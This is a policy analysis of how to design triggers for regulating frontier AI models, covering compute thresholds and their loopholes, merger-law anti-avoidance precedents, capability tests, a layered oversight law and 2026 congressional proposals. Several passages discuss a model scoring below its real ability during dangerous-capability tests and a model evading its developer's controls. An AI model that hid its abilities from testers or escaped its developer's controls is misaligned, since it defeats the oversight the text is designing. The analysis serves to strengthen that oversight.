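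### What is known about AI developers

The concern that developers will deliberately avoid compute thresholds rests on motive and opportunity. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) identifies four kinds of technique that could let a developer gain capability without crossing a threshold. The existence of these possible loopholes isn't evidence that any developer has deliberately used one.

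Low compute is weak evidence that a firm is avoiding the trigger, because better methods also reduce compute. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models fell below 10^26 FLOP, but the company has asked for a lower threshold, which suggests it is not trying to avoid the law.

Statistics won't soon settle whether developers are avoiding a threshold. If 5 models would normally fall just below it in a year and 7 do, the excess is 40 per cent, as in the merger example, but chance alone would produce 7 or more about a quarter of the time. Outsiders also have to estimate most developers' compute, and errors in those estimates would make any cluster below the threshold harder to detect. To prove avoidance, an authority would probably need internal records showing that a developer changed its plans because of the law.

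### Closing the gaps in a compute threshold

**Derived models.** A small model trained to imitate a large one can keep much of its ability. Epoch AI cites an early example, DistilBERT, which kept 97 per cent of the larger model's capabilities with 3 per cent of the compute. Most rules count only the compute used to train the small model itself. Pistillo and Villalobos recommend allowing for up to about a tenfold reduction in compute when a developer reuses a model, so a model trained with 2 × 10^24 FLOP could count as 2 × 10^25.

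That would treat an ordinary derived model like the best possible one. Counting all of the parent's training compute would catch even more harmless models, including tiny ones for phones. A better clause would require the developer to name the parent and submit test results, with heavier duties only if the derived model came close to the parent's dangerous abilities. It should cover altered copies of the parent and new models trained on the parent's output. SB 1047's definition of a derivative covered only copies.

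An early draft of SB 1047 covered any model that could reasonably be expected to perform as well on common benchmarks as one trained with more than 10^26 FLOP in 2024. This would have included both derived models and efficient new ones, but developers would have had to predict a model's performance before training it. The final bill dropped this wording.

A developer could stay below a compute threshold by splitting training into stages. Under Executive Order 14110, it was unclear whether fine-tuning counted. Pistillo and Villalobos suggested counting it once it exceeded 15 per cent of the original training compute, but that creates a second threshold to stay under. A developer could use 9 × 10^25 FLOP at first and 1.3 × 10^25 later, and the later stage would not count even though the total was above 10^26. Cumulative counting, which adds every stage from the first operation, avoids this.

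If two companies split the training of a model, each may stay below the threshold. California already groups affiliates when it counts revenue, and a law can do the same for compute. Common ownership is too narrow a test, though. HSF Kramer's *When Is a Transaction That Avoids HSR a Transaction for Avoidance?* (2026) describes how the British construction company Beazer bought $14.8 million of shares in Koppers in 1987, when the merger notification threshold was $15 million. A partnership between Beazer and two financial institutions bought more shares. No partner held half of the partnership, so formally nobody controlled it. Beazer later paid a $760,000 penalty.

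An AI law should add together the compute of all firms that train the same model under an agreement, even if they have different owners. It should exclude suppliers that only rent out chips, because otherwise cloud companies would count as frontier developers.

**Capability added in use.** Pistillo and Villalobos would take into account the computation a model uses to answer, but a developer can't know before training how much its customers will use. It would be easier to require new tests when the developer gives a model substantially more powerful tools or a much higher reasoning limit. The tests should use the strongest configuration on sale. If another company adds the tools, that company should be responsible for the tests, since the original developer may not know about the added tools.

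According to Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the EU and the former American rules relied on developers' own compute figures, and neither established an independent technical way to check them. Cloud companies' billing records already show how many chips a customer used and for how long. Ansari describes a proposal for providers to warn the authority when a customer's chip-hours reach a set fraction of the threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code. If the threshold is 10^25 operations, a chip that performs 4 × 10^14 operations per second needs about 6.9 million hours to reach it, so a provider could send a warning at a quarter of that, about 1.7 million chip-hours.

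One provider's records do not cover a developer's own data centre or its use of other providers, so the law should also require developers to keep training logs for several years and to give auditors access to them.

If a law's coverage depends on where a model is trained, developers can avoid it by training elsewhere. The EU AI Act instead covers any provider that places a model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based, so a developer can avoid it only by giving up European customers. The Act doesn't cover a laboratory that uses its model only internally in another country. Europe could oversee that laboratory only with the cooperation of the country's government.

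### A general anti-avoidance clause

Drafters will not foresee every arrangement, so American merger law has a general clause. Rule 801.90 requires the authorities to disregard any device that companies use to avoid notification, and to apply the law to the substance of the deal.

Canon's purchase of Toshiba's medical business is the clearest modern example. Toshiba needed the money before its financial year ended in March 2016, which left no time for a review. Canon paid $6.1 billion for options and a single non-voting share, while a specially created company held the voting shares until the review was over. The authorities argued that Canon had really bought the business in March. Canon and Toshiba each paid $2.5 million in fines, a combined 0.08 per cent of the price. A company that urgently needed cash might accept fines that small, so an AI law should link its fines to worldwide turnover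 or to the profit from an early release.

Staff at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) later explained that they ask whether the benefit of a deal's structure comes from avoiding or delaying the filing. Toshiba's wish to book the sale in time was legitimate, but it could do so only by delaying the filing. The same question would work well for AI. The clause would not apply to a developer that adopts a cheaper training method, because the developer benefits whether or not a threshold exists. It would apply to a developer that moved the last stage of training to a separate company for no technical or commercial reason.

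The clause helps less when a firm actually stays below the threshold. HSF Kramer argues that companies are allowed to price a deal just under the threshold, even to avoid filing, because they have not bought anything worth more. Wollmann's appendix says the law forbids manipulating deal values. Both can be right if manipulation means misstating a value, but a drafter should settle the point. Allowing developers to stop training at 9.9 × 10^25 FLOP seems right, since the model did use less compute than the threshold, and a reporting duty that starts somewhat lower would still bring it to the authority's attention.

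A general anti-avoidance clause also can't easily repair a narrow definition. In December 2025 Nvidia paid $20 billion for a non-exclusive licence to the technology of Groq, a chip designer, and hired its chief executive and core engineers. The companies did not file for merger review, because the FTC doesn't treat such a licence as an asset or hiring as an acquisition. Two senators suggested that the deal might breach Rule 801.90, which covers transactions structured to avoid filing. The law firm HSF Kramer disagrees, since Groq still operates and can license the technology to others. Lawmakers who want such deals reviewed should include them in the definition.

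### Avoidance when there is no line

Call-in powers and capability tests remove the reward for staying just under a compute figure, but they create other incentives:

| Design | What a firm must do to escape | How the authority would find out |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed compute threshold | Use less compute, or arrange for some of it not to count | Cloud records, training logs, surprisingly good test results |
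| Value-based test | Lower the price, or move money to another period, company or form of payment | Accounts, contracts, bunching below the line |
| Designation | Shrink or restructure before the decision | Data the firm must supply, regular reassessment |
| Call-in power | Keep the authority from noticing the case | Complaints, employees, cloud companies, unexplained compute |
| Capability test | Score below the model's real ability, or avoid testing | Sealed tests, outside testers, the developer's internal results |

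Evidence from American mergers suggests that some companies keep deals quiet to avoid scrutiny. The authorities can challenge a merger of any size, so companies below the notification threshold face something like a call-in power. Law firms have warned clients that announcing a deal can attract attention. Wollmann found in *Strategic announcements of nonreportable mergers* that, after the 2001 change, mergers with no published price rose by nearly 50 per cent relative to those with one.

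Wollmann recovered some of the missing prices from company accounts. American accounting rules require a listed company to report its total cash spending on acquisitions each year. If it spent $40 million and made one acquisition at an undisclosed price, the price was probably $40 million. An AI authority could use the same method by requiring large developers to report their total compute for the year and list their main training runs. If a developer used 9 × 10^26 FLOP but the listed runs accounted for only 6 × 10^26, the authority could ask how it used the rest.

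A developer that expects a call-in will compare the costs of openness and silence. Let R be the cost of a review, p the chance of a call-in after an announcement, q the chance if the developer keeps quiet, k the business it loses by keeping quiet, and F the fine for concealment. Silence pays if

k + q × (R + F) < p × R

Suppose, using invented numbers, that R is $40 million, p is 30 per cent, q is 5 per cent, k is $1 million and there is no fine. The developer can expect to lose $12 million by being open and $3 million by staying silent. If compute reports raise q to 15 per cent and the law adds a $60 million fine, the expected cost of silence rises to $16 million and the developer does better to be open. The authority can impose such a fine only if the law required the developer to report something, so a call-in power needs at least a basic duty to disclose.

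Quiet internal use is harder to deter, because a laboratory can benefit from a model in its own research without losing any business. California requires large frontier developers to report regularly on internal use, and these reports would help if they also covered powerful models below the compute threshold.

When a capability test triggers review, developers have a reason to want their models to score low. Kaplan's argument that a low score means selling a worse product holds for general ability, but few customers pay for skill at making pathogens. The law has worked if the developer removes that skill, but if the model still has it and only scores low during the test, the authority has cleared a dangerous model. Testers should examine the same version that the developer uses or sells, and check whether a little extra training restores the skill. They should also see the developer's own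 results, including any from before it added safeguards.

A developer might also avoid testing for dangerous abilities if the law applies only to abilities the developer knows about. The law should require these tests and treat a missing result as grounds for a call-in.

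## Combining triggers in one law and testing the result on real cases

A law with several triggers is harder to avoid than a law with one, because each way of avoiding review works against only some triggers. A developer that keeps compute low can avoid a compute threshold but not a capability test, and a model that scores below its real ability on a test may still appear in a cloud company's records. Britain's investment screening combines two triggers, compulsory notification and a call-in power. An AI law needs a capability test between them, because officials can judge most company purchases from documents but can't judge a model without testing it.

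### A law with three layers

The lowest layer is registration. A developer would register if it trained a model with more than 10^25 FLOP or spent more than $1 billion a year on AI research. It would then file a short form for every model above 10^25 FLOP, every smaller model derived from one of those, and its most capable model, however much compute that model used.

The middle layer is compulsory review. Every model with a form on file would undergo sealed tests before the developer gave it access to company systems or gave outsiders access to it. A score above a published level in biological weapons, hacking or evasion of human control would trigger a full review.

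Under the call-in power, the authority could review any other model that it reasonably suspected of posing one of the same three dangers.

| | Registration | Compulsory review | Call-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The developer, from its own figures | The authority's head of testing | The authority's board, by recorded vote |
| On what information | Compute, research spending, the parent of any derived model | Sealed tests of the strongest version | Complaints, employees' reports, cloud records, public test results |
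| By when | Two weeks after the developer crosses the line or knows that it will | Five working days to read the scores, then 30 days, extendable once by 30 | Within six months of release or a listed change, or of discovery if the model is internal; then 30 days |
| Appeal | A ruling within ten working days, then a tribunal | A specialist tribunal, within two weeks | The same tribunal |

The authority could suspend a model for up to ten days on its own, but would need written reasons and the tribunal's consent to extend the suspension.

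The law also has to say what happens if the authority misses its deadline. OpenAI has proposed that models undergo a compulsory evaluation by CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, before release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that CAISI couldn't block a release under that plan, and that a developer could go ahead if the evaluation ran late. Whether the requirement worked would therefore depend on CAISI's staffing. In the layered law, the developer could be allowed to offer the model through its own servers after a missed deadline, but not to publish the weights, since the authority can still reverse a hosted release.

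### Staff and testing capacity

The workloads below are invented, and assume that one person works 200 days a year.

| Layer | Cases a year | Work per case | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration and sealed tests | 80 forms | 13 staff-days | 5 |
| Compulsory review | 20 reviews | 8 people for 30 days | 32 |
| Call-in | 5 reviews, plus constant monitoring | 8 people for 30 days, plus 6 people monitoring | 10 |

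Compulsory review takes most of the staff because releases cluster, and the authority needs enough people to run four reviews at once. If developers spread their releases evenly, fewer than two reviews would be open on an average day (20 × 30 / 365 ≈ 1.6), and about 13 people could do the work. With half as many reviewers, the authority could still handle the yearly total, but it would miss deadlines in the busiest months, when several leading models come out together.

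A total of 47 posts is modest for a regulator. Finding the right people is harder than paying for the posts, because reviewers need security clearance and the skill to test whether a model can help with pathogens or network attacks. They also need secure computers large enough to run the model and to retrain it slightly to check for hidden abilities. The Carnegie Endowment's report on implementing SB 53, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), finds that California will need to strengthen its capacity for evaluation too.

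Outside evaluators could fill part of the gap, but developers might choose lenient ones. In its June 2026 policy framework, Anthropic (2026) suggests that government agencies rate evaluators on the rigour of their public reasoning and assign the best ones to developers at random in high-stakes cases. Random assignment seems worth making compulsory for any review that could end in a block.

### What Congress was considering in 2026

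None of the federal proposals has all three layers, though several have two.

| Proposal | What brings a model in | What the government could do | Latest status |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (House) | More than 10^26 operations, with duties that rise with the developer's size | Stop the deployment of risky models | Introduced on 23 July and sent to two committees |
| Senate draft | The most advanced capabilities, with no public number | Block certain releases, with a role for federal courts | Under negotiation in mid-October |
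| Anthropic's framework and draft bill | More than 10^25 FLOP, and either $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in research spending | Ask a judge to suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk | Confirmed by Anthropic in October, with no public sponsor |
| Amodei's principles | Training or internal use of a new frontier model, as well as release | Block releases, training runs and internal use | Essay of 30 November |

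The FRONTIER Act has the most conventional trigger. According to *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026), the bill would require large developers to publish a safety framework and the very largest to also hire licensed auditors. A Commerce Department official could change the compute threshold by rule, which is quicker than having Congress amend the statute. The official might need to do this immediately, because Anthropic disclosed in December that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train.

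The bill's sponsors stress how few firms it covers. In Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), Representative Scott Franklin says it focuses on a "handful of companies", and the bill's summary says it would replace a patchwork of state laws with uniform standards. Replacing state laws is also a main source of resistance. Democrats have rejected some federal proposals for fear they would weaken the laws in California, Illinois and New York, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), a blog post summarizing Politico's reporting.

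The Senate draft, which Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz are negotiating with Democrat Amy Klobuchar, relies on a standard. Developers would have a "duty of care" to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, and the commerce secretary could demand proof that they were taking reasonable steps, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). Such a duty doesn't go out of date when training methods change, but a new authority would have few past decisions to show developers what counts as reasonable.

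In September the senators were expected to introduce the bill within days, as Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*. A month later they were still negotiating. The main dispute is over who tests the models. Senator Maria Cantwell and some safety groups want the government to do more of the review, and Klobuchar has said any agreement must require developers to work with government experts. A separate Senate bill, for an AI Safety Board, would allow 45 days for a review, 50% longer than the layered law's first period.

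All of these bills will lapse if they haven't passed when the current Congress ends in early January. Democrats will control both chambers of the next Congress and have promised to make AI a priority. But Steven Cohen of Columbia University expects the Trump administration to veto whatever they pass, according to Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*.

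### Who has to go to court first

*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a power under which the government blocks a release and the company may then challenge the decision in federal court. Under Anthropic's draft bill, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a judge in Washington, D.C., before it could block a model. A 30-day case would therefore keep the model off the market for its duration under the Senate bill, while Anthropic's would leave it on sale. Because new models come out every 60 days or so, the side that benefits from the delay would get much of what it wants before the judge rules.

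The layered law uses a compromise from Anthropic's June framework. In an emergency, the agency could act immediately, but its order would lapse after a set period unless a court upheld it.

The draft bill also sets a high standard for the judge to apply. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026), there would have to be an imminent risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage, and the risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. The government could struggle to prove that a risk was imminent while there was still time to act, because the harm may come months after a model teaches someone to make a pathogen, once the person has bought equipment and practised. The summer's break-ins would probably not have met the test either, since none of them is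 known to have come near that scale of harm.

Amodei's November principles go much further than the draft his company was circulating six weeks earlier. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes five elements for legislation, including compulsory testing, evaluators based inside the laboratories and limits on how fast AI may improve itself. If a model posed an "unacceptable risk to the public", the government could block its training, internal use or release through a defined administrative process. In *AI*, the technology commentator Parekh (2026) calls this close to a licence to train, because the power would not depend on an imminent danger. Parekh adds that Amodei now prefers capability thresholds to a cap on research compute, because the thresholds reward developers for making their models safer.

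These principles would cover a dangerous unreleased model, which a power over releases can't. But "unacceptable risk" is as vague as "a serious danger to the public", so the statute would need to list the dangers.

### Whether the rules would favour incumbents

Critics on both left and right suspect Anthropic of proposing rules that benefit itself. The Patriot Post's *Amodei Says, 'Regulate Me, Please!'* (2026) asks who stands to benefit most from them. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic is winning the AI race and preparing to go public. Amodei has acknowledged that people accuse Anthropic of regulatory capture, or bending regulation to serve the firms it is supposed to control.

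Outsiders can work out whom each rule would burden, even though they cannot settle the question of motive. Compliance has large fixed costs. If the full set of duties cost a hypothetical $20 million a year, a developer with $500 million in revenue would spend 4 per cent of it on compliance, while one with $20 billion would spend 0.1 per cent. A revenue threshold exempts the smallest firms entirely but puts those just above it at a disadvantage. Phasing in the duties between, say, $500 million and $2 billion in revenue would reduce that disadvantage.

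Other parts of the proposals would affect competition in different ways. The draft bill would allow only Commerce to seek to halt a model, and would require it to go through a judge. That would have protected Anthropic from June's export-control letter, but it would protect its competitors equally. A limit on using much more capable models to build their successors would bind the leading laboratory first and give others time to catch up. A power to block training could instead favor established laboratories if the agency wrote its tests with their help and expected newcomers to have the same expensive safeguards.

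The three invented developers from the discussion of money tests show why scope matters. Anthropic's proposal would cover Kestrel, the start-up with an excellent model, no sales and $1.4 billion of research spending. It would not cover Harbour, the retailer with a weak chatbot, because it counts only revenue from AI. The FRONTIER Act's 10^26 threshold would cover Harbour and miss Kestrel. Anthropic's scope is better on this comparison, although it would miss Lantern, the state-backed laboratory, unless the law counted Lantern's free computing as spending.

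Karpf objects mainly to letting the industry govern itself. That is a reason to have a public authority set the trigger, with companies' proposals as one source of advice among several.

### Five designs and five cases

The test below uses five invented models. Each resembles a kind that has caused trouble for existing laws.

- **Efficient:** a frontier model trained with 6 × 10^25 FLOP. Its developer has $5 billion in revenue, spends $3 billion a year on research and offers the model through its own servers.
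- **Internal:** a model trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP by the same developer, which uses it for research and never releases it.
- **Derived:** a small model that the same developer trained on a large model's output. It took 2 × 10^24 FLOP, including the compute that generated the text, and keeps most of the large model's hacking skill.
- **Ordinary:** a mediocre chatbot that a rich retailer trained with 3 × 10^26 FLOP.
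- **Foreign:** a model trained abroad with 4 × 10^25 FLOP. Its developer has $30 million in revenue and publishes the weights without telling the authority.

All except the ordinary model are dangerous enough to need a review.

Every design leads to the same full review, so that only the triggers differ. The design combining 10^26 FLOP with $500 million in revenue uses California's timing, with a filing at release and recurring reports on internal use. The design combining 10^25 FLOP with designation uses Europe's timing, with notice during training and the main duties starting at release. Under the capability benchmark, developers submit every new model for a sealed test before release, and the authority may also test any publicly available model. Call-in alone requires no filings. As in the earlier examples, a filing or test costs the developer $0.2 million and a full review costs $3 million.

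| Model | 10^26 FLOP and revenue | 10^25 FLOP and designation | Capability benchmark | Call-in alone | Layered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient | Missed | Reviewed before release, $3.2m | Reviewed before release, $3.2m | Reviewed after release if noticed, $3m | Reviewed before release, $3.2m |
| Internal | Report but no review, $0.2m | Notice but no review, $0.2m | Missed | Reviewed only if somebody reports it, $3m | Reviewed before wide internal use, $3.2m |
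| Derived | Missed | Reviewed after release if noticed, $3m | Reviewed before release, $3.2m | Reviewed after release if noticed, $3m | Reviewed before release, $3.2m |
| Ordinary | Reviewed needlessly, $3.2m | Reviewed needlessly, $3.2m | Tested and cleared, $0.2m | Left alone, $0 | Tested and cleared, $0.2m |
| Foreign | Missed | Reviewed after publication, $3m | Reviewed after publication, $3m | Reviewed after publication, $3m | Reviewed after publication, $3m |

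The only model that gets a full review under the 10^26 design is the retailer's harmless chatbot. This is partly because the cases were chosen to test weak points. A dangerous model that a rich laboratory trained with 5 × 10^26 FLOP would get a review before release under every design except call-in alone. But the efficient model is no longer an unusual case, and the 10^26 design misses it.

The benchmark measures danger most directly, but it misses the internal model completely because of when the test is required. If developers have to submit a model only before release, a model kept inside the company is never tested, however dangerous it is. This is the most serious gap in the benchmark column, because the break-in at Hugging Face involved a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The layered law closes the gap by requiring the test before the model gets access to company systems.

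The benchmark handles the derived model better than either compute threshold does, because a model's score doesn't depend on how the developer built it. The layered law does equally well only because the developer has to list its derived models. If an outsider had copied the large model's answers to train a small one, the authority would receive no form and would have to rely on the call-in power after release. The benchmark would have the same problem with anyone who ignored the duty to submit.

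The foreign model is the easiest of the five to find and the hardest to stop. Anyone can download it, so the authority could start testing within hours without the developer's help, but by then thousands of other people may have copies. The authority would also bear most of the cost, since a developer that skipped the filing is unlikely to pay for the review. A late review is still useful, because the authority could warn software makers about the attacks the model makes possible and order domestic cloud companies not to host it. The threat of losing those hosts might persuade some foreign laboratories to file before they publish, but whichever trigger the law uses, it won't persuade a laboratory that has no interest in the domestic market.

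The European-style design might avoid the needless review of the retailer's chatbot if the retailer rebutted the presumption, perhaps before it had a finished model to test. Under the layered law, the test results determine whether the chatbot needs a review, at a cost of $0.2 million.

That saving comes at a cost to other developers. Registration would cost developers $16 million a year for 80 forms, mostly for models that turn out to be harmless, while call-in alone would cost them nothing until the authority acted. The forms are worth paying for if they prevent even one missed case a year, at the $20 million average assumed in the first cost example.

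The table also assumes that the sealed tests work. Suppose they detect a dangerous model only 70 per cent of the time, and the authority later notices and calls in half of the models they miss. The layered law would then find

0.7 + (0.3 × 0.5) = 85 per cent

of the dangerous models that go through testing, against 70 per cent for a benchmark with no call-in power behind it. The extra 15 per cent would come late, after staff or customers had begun using the model. Better tests would help more than better monitoring, so a government with money for only one should spend it on the tests.

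The results in the table would also change over time. If algorithms keep improving sixfold a year, a developer could build the efficient model a year later with 10^25 FLOP, just at the European-style threshold, and soon afterwards with less. Once it needs less, the authority would have to notice the model and designate it. Under the layered law, the developer would still have to register the model, because it spends more than $1 billion a year on research and must register its most capable model regardless of compute. A start-up that built an equally good model on a smaller budget would no longer have to register, and the authority could review the model only by using its call-in power.
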